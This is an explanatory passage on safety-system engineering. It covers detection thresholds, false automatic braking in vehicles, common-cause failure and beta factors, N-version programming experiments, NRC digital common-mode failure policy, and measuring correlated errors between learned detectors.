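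Cruise paid for both investigations, so they may not have been independent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report covers almost nothing of what happened between the two companies. The technical findings are easier to trust because they reflect so badly on Cruise. Press summaries are another source of error. Luu read five news stories and then skimmed the report, and suspected that the writers of four of the stories had not read it.

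The Cruise robotaxi did its worst damage after it had already stopped, when it moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Staying put for a few minutes would have blocked a lane, while moving could badly hurt anyone underneath, so moving needed much stronger evidence than stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* proposes that a robotaxi should wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. That rule would not have helped here, because the software did not remember that it might have hit one. A broader rule, to wait after any collision, would have avoided this problem but blocked more lanes. Waiting also has to work when a whole fleet does it at once, and Waymo's cars held up traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

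### Setting the threshold

A detector reduces its evidence to a number, such as a temperature or a model's danger score, and fires when the number passes a threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold, the system catches more real dangers and catches them earlier, but it also fires more often when there is no danger. A better sensor or model can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, which moving the threshold cannot do.

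The right exchange depends on how common real demands are and how bad each error is. For a threshold θ, the expected harm per year is

H(θ) = d × m(θ) × L₁ + s(θ) × L₂

where d is the number of demands a year, m(θ) the chance of failing on a demand, s(θ) the number of spurious trips a year, L₁ the average harm from a missed demand and L₂ the average harm from a spurious trip. The best threshold is the one that makes H smallest.

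For the reactor, a missed demand counts as one harmful event and a spurious quench as 1/200 of one. With one automatic channel, the total is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0025 harmful events a year

or one in 400 years. Spurious trips account for a fifth of it. The operator alone allows 0.02 harmful events a year, so the machine's advantage drops from tenfold to eightfold.

The next table compares this setting with two others. The error rates for the low and high thresholds are invented, but they change in the direction real ones would.

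| Threshold | Fails on demand | Spurious trips a year | Harm from missed demands | Harm from spurious trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 200 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| High | 1 in 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The low threshold improves the response to real demands only slightly, partly because a stuck valve stays stuck at any threshold, and it causes ten times as many spurious quenches.

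The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that 1 in 200 spurious quenches causes harm. If only 1 in 2,000 did, the low threshold would be best, at 0.0015 harmful events a year. If 1 in 10 did, the high threshold would be best by a small margin. The formula also counts a burned technician and a burst reactor as one harmful event each. A designer who thinks a burst reactor is far worse should raise L₁, which favours a lower threshold. L₂ should include ruined batches if the owner cares about them, and it should also include the chance that people will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

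One spurious trip in ten years is a strict limit, because the reactor runs for 8,760 hours a year and the detector can be wrong in any of them. Suppose the detector makes one independent check an hour. (A real detector would read its sensors every second or so, because hourly readings are too slow for a ten-minute deadline, but readings a second apart are nearly identical and so aren't independent.) To hold spurious trips to 0.1 a year, the chance of a false trip at each check can be no more than 0.1/8,760, or about 1 in 88,000.

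Even then, the channel trips correctly 0.198 times a year and falsely 0.1 times, so about a third of all trips are false. This share is high because the base rate of real demands is low. A detector that tripped falsely at 1 check in 1,000, which might be advertised as 99.9% accurate, would cause almost nine spurious quenches a year on this reactor, and about 98% of its trips would be false. Those quenches would cause 0.044 harmful events a year, more than twice as many as the operator allows without automation.

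### False emergency braking

The best public record of spurious trips comes from cars, because drivers complain to NHTSA when their cars brake for no reason. NHTSA first opens a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis. ABC News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* describes the engineering analysis as the last step before the agency can seek a recall.

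| Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Crash reports, all sources | Latest published step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | 1,294 | 47 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 1,182 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 106 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 44 | 1 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
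| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 32 | 24 | Information request, April 2026 |

Complaint counts are a poor guide to how often a system misfires. In the Daimler case, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts reports on 347 separate vehicles, about ten times the number of complaints, because most reports went to the manufacturer rather than to NHTSA. One report involved a death. Publicity also affects the counts. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that complaints about Teslas rose around a recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation. None of these counts includes the distance the vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a rate of spurious trips from them.

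The Tesla case is separate because it concerned cruise control and driver assistance, which NHTSA distinguishes from emergency braking. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast, sunny road with shadows. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions among 25,900 reports. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and NHTSA counted only 19 incidents in 2025. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

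Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the inadvertent braking or called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records this pattern for the Insight and Passport, and NHTSA also found it for the CR-V and Accord. Both accounts can be true, since a system that works as designed will still sometimes brake unnecessarily. Honda made a similar argument in a class action over the CR-V and Accord, conceding that the system was imperfect but denying that imperfection amounts to a legal defect. Carscoops reports that the owners lost after eight years.

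Hyundai's May 2026 recall shows most directly how a threshold can go wrong. It covered more than 421,000 vehicles and followed 376 reports and four crashes in which a following car hit the Hyundai from behind, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, Hyundai explains that the camera software was "conservatively tuned" and so could brake earlier than the driver expected. This tuning reduced the risk of hitting the car in front but increased the risk of being hit from behind.

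Some false braking has nothing to do with the threshold. In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 trucks because their radar software did not save its settings correctly and reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. The trucks could then brake for stationary objects in the next lane, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The remedy is a software update. A higher threshold would have hidden some of these errors, but the trucks would also have missed some real obstacles.

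In the Daimler case, NHTSA found that all three versions of the company's own braking system failed at similar rates, while another supplier's system, fitted to the same truck models of the same years, drew significantly fewer claims. Different fleets may have bought the two systems, but the gap suggests that false braking depends a good deal on design and isn't just an unavoidable result of having automatic brakes.

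False braking does not cancel the benefit of automatic braking. The Honda investigation covers nearly 3 million cars, which must have been involved in many thousands of rear-end crashes over the years in question. If automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car strikes the one ahead, false braking would have to be under-reported by a factor of hundreds to outweigh that benefit. The balance is harder to judge for the trucks, because the crash reports are more serious and the studies of benefits covered cars.

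### Warning first or acting at once

A graded response starts mild and strengthens as the danger becomes more certain or urgent. Honda's emergency braking has three stages, according to a company description quoted in *Honda Accord, CR-V Automatic Emergency Braking Problems*. The car first gives visual and audible alerts. If the risk grows and the driver does nothing, it brakes lightly. If the system determines that a collision is unavoidable, it brakes hard.

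The advantage follows from the formula. A false chime does almost no harm, so its threshold can be low. Needless hard braking can cause a crash, so its threshold should be much higher. On the reactor, an alarm could sound on weak evidence, the controller could cut the feed on better evidence, and the quench valve could open only on strong evidence. If the coolant pump recovered before the valve opened, the plant would keep its batch.

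A graded response takes time, though. At 62 mph, a car needs roughly 50 metres to stop on a dry road with full braking. If the system first gives the driver a second and a half to respond, the car covers another 40 metres, so the sensors must recognise the hazard at about 90 metres. Recognition is less reliable at that distance, so the early stage will misfire more often. When a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has no time for stages and must brake at once.

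The stages also provide less protection against false detections than they seem to. They usually rely on the same sensors, so a phantom object that persists can trigger all of them. Despite the three stages, owners of CR-Vs and Accords complained that their cars suddenly slowed sharply without warning. According to NHTSA, truck drivers in the Daimler case reported braking that ranged from a brief touch to a complete stop in the travel lane.

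In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Daimler for the logic and thresholds behind each stage, any requirement the company set on false positives, and the system's receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of real dangers a detector catches against the share of harmless situations that set it off, as the threshold varies. Outsiders would need these figures to judge whether a manufacturer had sensibly balanced missed dangers against false alarms, but manufacturers seldom publish them.

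A graded response works best when the early steps are reversible and have time to take effect. A driver can recover from a second of light braking, but cold liquid added to a reactor can't be taken back out. If time runs out before the evidence is clear, the system has to choose anyway, and the expected-harm formula applies again.

### What a confidence score adds

For one decision, the formula reduces to a simple rule. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the system should act when

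p × L₁ > (1 − p) × L₂

The system should quench the reactor when the odds of a real cooling failure exceed 1 to 200. Applying this threshold requires the probability that the failure is real. A learned detector usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, but that score is often not this probability.

Suppose the detector reports 0.93. Its developers had few real failures to work with, so they trained it on data in which half the examples were failures. In that mixture, a score of 0.93 may well mean a 93% chance of failure, which makes the evidence about 13 times more likely if the cooling has failed than if it hasn't. On the working reactor, the cooling fails in only 1 hour in about 44,000. Multiplying those odds by 13 gives a chance of roughly 1 in 3,300 that the cooling has failed. That is enough to justify asking an operator to check the coolant flow, but far too low to justify a quench,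 which would require a score above about 0.995.

This correction works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 93% of the test cases scored 0.93 are failures. Engineers can check this on test data and rescale the scores if they are off, but checking it in service is much harder. A single reactor loses its cooling once in five years, so even a company with a hundred identical reactors would see only about 20 real failures a year. Near the quench threshold, a score of 0.999 implies about ten times the odds of failure that 0.99 does, and 20 cases are too few to show which score is correct.

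An uncalibrated score can still be useful if higher scores reliably go with greater danger. Engineers can then rank cases by score and choose a cut-off from the errors they observe, without reading the score as a probability. However, they can't get L₁ and L₂ from the score or from training data on temperatures. Someone has to decide how many spurious quenches are worth accepting to prevent one runaway reaction.

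Unfamiliar situations are a more serious problem. Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that these models cannot cope with missing information or judge whether their estimates are good enough for the situation. Her claim is too broad, since some learned detectors do flag inputs unlike their training data, but her concern applies to the rare demands that safety systems exist for. A model that has never seen a particular kind of cooling failure may give it a score of 0.02, and no threshold practical for everyday operation would catch it. A fixed temperature limit that operates separately from the model could still open the quench valve.

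## Calculating what redundancy is worth when channels share faults

A fixed temperature limit that operates separately from a learned detector is a second channel, and it adds protection only when it works and the detector doesn't. The simplest way to estimate its value is to assume that the two fail independently. If each fails on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Real channels usually share some faults, so they fail together more often than this.

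### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, proposed the standard correction in the 1970s. The analyst splits a channel's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β of p, called the beta factor, comes from causes that disable every channel at once, such as a faulty calibration reference shared by all the thermometers. The rest, (1 − β)p, comes from causes that disable only one channel, such as a broken wire.

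Two channels can then fail together in two ways. A shared cause disables both with probability βp, or each happens to fail from a cause of its own, with probability ((1 − β)p)². Together:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum slightly overcounts, because both things could happen on the same demand, but at such small probabilities the error is negligible. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

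The pair is about nine times as reliable as one channel, but it would be 100 times as reliable if the channels failed independently. More than nine-tenths of the pair's failures come from shared causes, which account for a tenth of each channel's failures.

### Voting on the reactor

Shared causes can also produce spurious trips. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which its staff use to review digital protection systems, points out that a common-mode failure can trigger a safety function when it isn't needed as well as disable one. For the reactor, suppose that β is 0.1 for both kinds of failure. One channel trips spuriously 0.1 times a year, with shared causes contributing 0.01 trips a year and causes specific to that channel contributing 0.09.

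Under 1-out-of-2 voting, a spurious trip in either channel quenches the reactor. The result is 0.01 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.19 spurious quenches a year, nearly twice as many as with one channel.

Under 2-out-of-3 voting, a single faulty channel can't cause a quench. If chance coincidences between independent spurious trips are rare enough to ignore, only the shared ones remain, at 0.01 a year. The price is a slightly higher failure probability on demand, because any two of the three channels failing is enough to defeat the system. There are three such pairs, so the probability is about

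βp + 3((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000243 ≈ 0.00124

The table combines these figures with the earlier assumptions of 0.2 losses of cooling a year and harm from 1 spurious quench in 200.

| Arrangement | Fails on demand | Spurious trips a year | Harm from missed demands | Harm from spurious trips | Total harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.1 | not counted | 0.02 | not counted | 0.02 |
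| One channel | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.00005 | 0.0038 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.00108 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 0.00095 | 0.0012 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.00124 | 0.01 | 0.00025 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

Adding a second channel with 1-out-of-2 voting removes almost nine-tenths of the harm from missed demands but only halves total harm, because most of the remaining harm comes from spurious quenches. Requiring both channels to agree (2-out-of-2) is worse than having one channel, because either one can block the response. The 2-out-of-3 arrangement is best, with one harmful event in about 3,400 years. Assuming that the channels fail independently would give an estimate of one in about 17,000 years.

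The ranking depends on how often a spurious quench causes harm. If fewer than about 1 in 5,500 spurious quenches did, 1-out-of-2 would beat 2-out-of-3, and with one fewer channel. That is one reason to use 1-out-of-2 where a needless shutdown is cheap and safe.

These figures also apply only if each channel has its own sensor, controller and valve. Designers are often tempted to install three thermometers but only one quench valve, because valves are expensive. If that valve sticks on 1 demand in 200, the failure probability can't fall below 0.005, however many thermometers there are. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness on the input side, because its flight-control software acted on data from a single sensor.

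### Why another identical channel hardly helps

If any one of n channels is enough to quench the reactor, the probability that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Only the second term depends on n. It is 0.000081 for two channels and less than a millionth for three, so the total falls from 0.00108 to 0.0010007. With ten channels, the total would still be 0.001. Under this model, identical channels can never improve on a single one by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 10 here.

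Reducing β helps much more. At a β of 0.05, two channels fail together on about 0.0006 of demands, which is lower than any number of channels can achieve at 0.1. To reduce β, the designer can give the channels separate power supplies and cable routes, have them measure different quantities, choose different makers, or have different technicians calibrate them on different days.

The model exaggerates the point a little, because it treats every shared cause as fatal to every channel. Real ones sometimes spare one. A technician might miscalibrate two thermometers, notice the mistake and get the third right. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory wrote and the agency published in June 2026 as NUREG/CR-7313, describes how Norway's offshore industry allows for this. Its method, PDS, multiplies the shared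 term by a factor that depends on the voting rule:

- 1 for 1-out-of-2
- 0.5 for 1-out-of-3
- 0.3 for 1-out-of-4
- 2 for 2-out-of-3

A third channel can therefore halve the shared term if any one channel can act alone. Under 2-out-of-3 voting, the shared term doubles, because a cause that disables only two channels still defeats the system. Applying the factor of 2 to both missed demands and spurious trips raises the reactor's 2-out-of-3 total from 0.0003 to about 0.00055, which is still less than half the figure for 1-out-of-2.

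An operator may be worth more than a fourth channel, even if the operator is less reliable, because another channel of the same kind would share the existing channels' faults. Suppose that the reactor has 2-out-of-3 protection and the operator has a separate thermometer, alarm and quench line. An operator who fails 1 time in 10 would still catch nine-tenths of the demands that the machine misses, which would cut the harm from those demands from 0.00025 to 0.000025 a year. This estimate is optimistic, since an operator who rarely handles the emergency loses practice.

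### Choosing a value for beta

These calculations now depend almost entirely on β, and good estimates of it are scarce. The next table leaves out the PDS voting factors and shows how the reactor's 2-out-of-3 total changes with some of the β values collected in NRC's review. Most of these β values describe only the logic, so applying them to whole channels is a simplification.

| Where the value comes from | β | Harmful events a year |
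|---|---|---|
| PDS, hardwired safety logic | 0.03 | 0.00013 |
| PDS, programmable safety controllers | 0.05 | 0.00018 |
| PDS, standard industrial controllers | 0.07 | 0.00023 |
| Assumption for the example reactor | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| A research case study of nuclear trip processors | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.0005 to 0.0006 |
| Nordic practice, identical software modules | 1 | 0.0025 |

The PDS figures for control logic rest largely on expert judgement and manufacturers' estimates. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, has also proposed 0.05 for digital components in nuclear plants. It pooled data from several sources, and the value applies only to plants that have followed its engineering framework for avoiding design errors.

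IEC 61508 offers a scoring method instead. The assessor gives credit for measures such as physical separation and diversity, accounts for how well online diagnostics reveal faults, and converts the score into a β. This at least makes designers look for shared causes one by one. But the conversion relies on engineering judgement, and the method doesn't explicitly cover software faults.

Analysts in an older NRC study had to assume a value for β because nobody had measured it. The unavailability they calculated for a digital system that starts emergency cooling in a nuclear plant was nearly proportional to that value. It was 1.7 in a million with β at 0.01, 19 in a million at 0.1 and 42 in a million at 0.2.

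### Separately written programs that fail together

Copies of the same software are the worst case. Two valves of the same make wear at different rates, so many of their failures come at different times. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is in every copy, so an input that triggers it in one copy triggers it in every other copy that receives it. This is why Nordic analysts set β to 1, which makes three channels no better than one against such a mistake.

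In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. The idea borrows from the success of redundant hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that redundancy helps hardware so much because physical wear causes independent failures, and that the same benefit doesn't immediately follow for software.

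Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why separate work isn't enough. They imagined all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. A program picked at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs written separately both fail on a particular input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

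P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. It can be positive even if the teams never talk to each other or copy code, as long as they find the same inputs difficult.

Suppose the temperature rises unusually slowly in 1 of every 10 cooling failures, a tenth of all programs would miss those cases, and every program handles the rest. One program fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of demands. Two fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which is ten times the rate if their failures were independent and the same as the shared term at β = 0.1. A third separately written program would help, unlike a third copy. If any one of the three could trip the reactor, all three would fail together on 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001 of demands.

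Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It can also be negative, in which case the two fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, a program that monitors the reactor's temperature may be poor at detecting slow rises. One that monitors coolant flow easily detects those caused by a failed pump, but misses cases where the coolant flows normally and is too warm to cool the reactor. If no input were difficult for both programs, they would never fail together.

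Both models are more useful for choosing designs than for calculating reliability, because nobody can measure θ for every input. They suggest that giving two teams different methods and signals is worth more than physically separating the teams.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the independence assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

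The programs were quite reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for the problem used in the experiment.

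The experiment's counts suggest that using multiple versions improves reliability, although engineers often cite the experiment as proof that it doesn't work. A majority vote among three versions picked at random would have failed about 37 times in a million. A single version failed 19 times as often, but the vote would have failed only once in a million if the versions failed independently. When one version failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 0.02, lower than any value in the table above.

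Using 0.02 for a safety system would be rash, though, because those versions had the ordinary faults of student programs. Careful testing removes the easy faults first, and the ones that survive may be those that every team finds hard to avoid, so β could rise as p falls. The experiment also used a single specification both for writing the programs and for checking them, so a mistake in the specification would have counted as correct behaviour in all 27.

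Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, mainly questioning whether students working without the strict development rules they recommended were a fair test. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had described their work inaccurately. A single clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, and the burden of proving independence is on anyone who wants to multiply two failure probabilities together. The critics may still be right that professional teams would share fewer errors.

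Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot justify the assumption that channels fail independently at the reliability aircraft and similar systems need. A common target for critical flight functions is one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of operation. Anyone who could test a pair of programs for that long would know the pair's reliability directly and wouldn't need the assumption. Experiments are still useful at more modest reliability, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written programs have brought them back.

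### What nuclear operating records show

Nuclear plants are a good place to look for real common-mode failures because they have had redundant digital equipment for decades and must report many of their problems. For NUREG/CR-7313, the Idaho researchers used two databases to examine whether those records could support estimates of failure rates and common-cause parameters such as β.

| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
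|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Digital failures after screening | 43 | 636, provisionally |
| Hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software and appear in both counts. The NRC reports cover events serious enough that plants must tell the regulator, while the industry database includes much more routine trouble. More than half of the 636 events affected radiation monitors or plant process computers.

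Digital faults caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns between 2016 and 2023, or 5.6%. The share of all reports to the NRC that involved digital faults rose from 1.4% to 5.6% over the period, but this is weak evidence that digital systems are getting worse. Total reports fell by more than half, and there were never more than eight digital ones a year. The researchers didn't test the trend for significance, and plants were installing more digital equipment.

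The researchers did not calculate their own β. Calculating a failure probability requires the number of demands or operating hours, which the industry database records for pumps, valves and generators but not for software. The cause is also unknown for 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software ones, so analysts can't tell whether those failures share a cause. Keyword searches may have missed some reports to the NRC as well. The researchers recommend collecting better data, including demand counts for digital components.

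NRC's report reviews earlier studies that cover shared faults in more detail. EPRI examined 322 digital events at American plants from 1987 to 2006, of which 49 involved safety systems. In 27 of those 49, more than one redundant channel had the same defect, but EPRI found no case in which a whole safety system actually failed from a shared digital cause. It found one potential case, in which a software design error could have let an automatic self-test block the signal for emergency cooling, though operators could have started the cooling by hand. Brookhaven National Laboratory later counted 97 digital events between 2005 and 2016 and classified 18 as potential or confirmed common-mode failures.

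It seems that shared defects are common but rarely cause complete failures. Latent defects do nothing until something triggers them, and safety systems are simpler than ordinary control systems and get much more scrutiny. But the absence of a complete failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because real demands on these systems are so rare that a serious defect could go untriggered for decades. EPRI warned that there was too little data on safety-system demands for statistical analysis, and that event records leave out the many upgrades that worked well.

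### The American policy on digital common-mode failures

The NRC has handled faults whose probability it can't estimate by assuming that they happen. Under a 1993 policy, applicants had to assume a common-mode failure in the digital protection system. If that failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing either the same function or a different one that would suffice.

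Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the agency's commissioners to let applicants use risk analysis as well. He was the NRC's executive director for operations at the time. The commissioners approved the change with edits in May 2023, in a memorandum known as SRM-SECY-22-0076. Its four points, which NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* sets out, are roughly these:

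1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and its diversity, and show that it has found and addressed the weaknesses to digital common-mode failures. The depth of the assessment should match the risk.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-mode failure with realistic "best-estimate" calculations, a risk-informed approach, or both.
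3. The applicant must show that each failure is reasonably prevented, mitigated or not significant to risk. If a failure is significant and other measures aren't shown to be adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
4. The main control room must have independent and diverse displays and controls, so that operators can start the most important safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose another approach if the design is comparably safe.

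The main change is in the third point, which makes diversity one of several possible ways to address a shared failure that could disable a safety function. Diversity used to be required in every such case. The diverse means can be automatic or manual, provided it acts in time, and it doesn't need to be safety-grade if its quality is good enough.

The commissioners went further than their staff on the fourth point. Dorman argued that subjecting the manual controls to risk analysis wasn't practical, since without them operators couldn't run critical functions after a common-mode failure. Applicants could still ask for an exemption. The commissioners kept the requirement but wrote the alternative into the policy itself.

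### Requiring diversity or accepting a risk analysis

The nuclear industry had wanted a larger change. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a white paper for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, makes three main arguments against relying on diversity alone.

Diverse systems cost money to design and maintain, which delays the replacement of obsolete equipment with better digital versions. Campbell cites a utility whose digital upgrades cut the rates of associated emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%, depending on the system. However, these upgrades were to turbine and feedwater controls, not protection systems, and the figures are the utility's own.

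Diversity also adds complexity, which can cause accidents. The white paper cites aviation specialists who blame the complexity of diverse systems for errors that led to crashes.

Campbell cites EPRI research that found errors in system requirements to be the leading contributor to a set of nuclear events. If a safety system and its diverse backup follow the same wrong requirement, engineers will build the mistake into both and then confirm that each meets the requirement. The white paper recommends structured hazard analysis, in which engineers work through how a design could lead to unsafe actions. In trials it cites, teams used this method to find known defects in some digital designs without knowing about them beforehand.

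This is a good argument against writing the same function twice, but a weaker one against diversity in general. In the Eckhardt-Lee model, a wrong requirement is an input on which θ is 1, so every team's program fails. Littlewood and Miller's extension suggests addressing this by giving the backup a different function. If the main system's specification contains the wrong temperature limit, a second program with that limit will fail too, but a backup that trips on coolant flow may still work. The NRC's policy explicitly accepts a diverse means that performs a different function.

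The dispute over numbers is harder to resolve because a risk analysis needs a probability for the common-mode failure, and Dorman says experience is too limited to estimate one with confidence. So for the most safety-significant equipment, the staff won't approve an argument that good design has made the failure unlikely. They will consider a bounding analysis, in which the applicant assigns a pessimistic probability, perhaps 1, and shows that the risk is still acceptable.

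For the reactor, a probability of 1 means counting on none of the three channels. If the operator has an independent alarm and quench line, 0.02 harmful events a year remain. That is 20 times a target of, say, 0.001, so the designer has to add a diverse automatic trip or find another adequate measure. For a hazard that arises only once in 10,000 years, the same pessimistic assumption gives at most 0.0001 harmful events a year, even with no operator, and the analysis would support leaving diversity out.

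According to NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the Nuclear Energy Institute also objected to this approach. It argued that combining a probability of 1 with other pessimistic assumptions, such as those in fire analyses, could distort the results, and it asked for justified best estimates instead. The staff refused, saying that the available data don't support best estimates, though a reviewer may accept a conservative value below 1 with a good technical justification.

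The staff have the stronger argument for now, and NUREG/CR-7313 supports it. Four years after Dorman's paper, researchers with access to both databases still couldn't calculate a β. EPRI's 0.05 doesn't solve the problem, because it is the share of component failures that occur together, and calculating the probability of system failure from it also requires a failure rate for the software. The industry is right, however, that assuming failure every time can misdirect spending. A plant might spend millions on a second digital system when a simpler measure would deal with the same fault.

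One such measure is a watchdog, a small independent circuit that moves the valves and breakers to their safe positions if the main software stops running properly. The industry suggested it as an alternative to full diversity, and the staff agreed to add an example of an alternative approach to their guidance. A watchdog protects against software that freezes or crashes, but not against software that keeps running normally and shows a hot reactor as cool.

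## Checking whether AI components fail independently

A watchdog can't catch a learned detector's wrong answers, but a second model might, provided that the two models fail on different cases. Engineers can check this before installing either model by testing both on the same cases and counting how often they fail together.

### How learned components come to share faults

Training data are probably the most common source of shared faults. Because real cooling failures are rare, two teams building detectors for the reactor may well use the same few records and the same simulator. If the temperature never rises slowly in those data, neither detector learns to recognise a slow rise.

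In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a preprint from two insurers, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) tested whether ordinary prediction models make correlated errors. They trained several kinds of model on the same house-price data, and every pair had positively correlated errors. On small images, two convolutional networks made errors very similar to each other's but not to those of simpler kinds of model. They also built eight house-price models that each lacked a different input variable, and the errors still correlated moderately to strongly. Giving each detector a slightly different set of sensors may therefore do little to make their failures independent. They used small training sets and didn't try to make the models accurate, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

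Detectors can also share a base model. Many developers start from a large general model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own data. Two detectors that start from the same base can inherit its gaps, even if their developers work separately.

Models that share inputs can fail together even if they have nothing else in common. If two detectors read the same reactor thermometer and it sticks at a normal temperature, both will report that the reactor is healthy even if it is overheating. AI agents have the same problem when they retrieve the same outdated document or query the same database.

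Finally, some conditions are new to every model, such as a change in feedstock or a restart after a long shutdown. The same inputs are then difficult for all the models, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model.

Buying components from different companies addresses only some of the causes of shared failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint on AI in software security, lists data, base model, training procedure and tools among the things two components may share. A different vendor uses a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but both vendors have usually trained on much of the same public data.

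### Counting joint errors

Suppose engineers run two learned detectors, A and B, on 1,000 simulated cooling failures and record which failures each one misses.

| Type of case | Cases | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rises slowly | 100 | 45 | 38 | 20 | 17.1 |
| All others | 900 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 2 |

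A misses 5% of the 1,000 cases and B misses 4%. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to miss 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2 cases. Both miss 20, ten times as many, so adding B to A cuts the missed cases from 50 to 20.

The correlation between their errors is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) = (0.02 − 0.002) / 0.0427 = 0.42

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p₁₂ is the joint error rate. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means that the detectors miss exactly the same cases.

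The detectors' raw agreement rate would be misleading. A and B are both right or both wrong in 95% of cases, but two independent detectors this accurate would agree in 91.4% of cases. A measure called error consistency divides the excess agreement by the largest possible excess. Here it is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), which is also 0.42.

Most of the overlap comes from cases where the temperature rises slowly (the first row of the table). Each detector misses about four in ten of these cases, and independent errors at those rates would produce 17 joint misses. The detectors therefore overlap mainly because both are weak on slow rises, and less because they make the same specific mistake. A third detector with the same weakness would add little, but one that measures coolant flow might catch most of the 20 joint misses.

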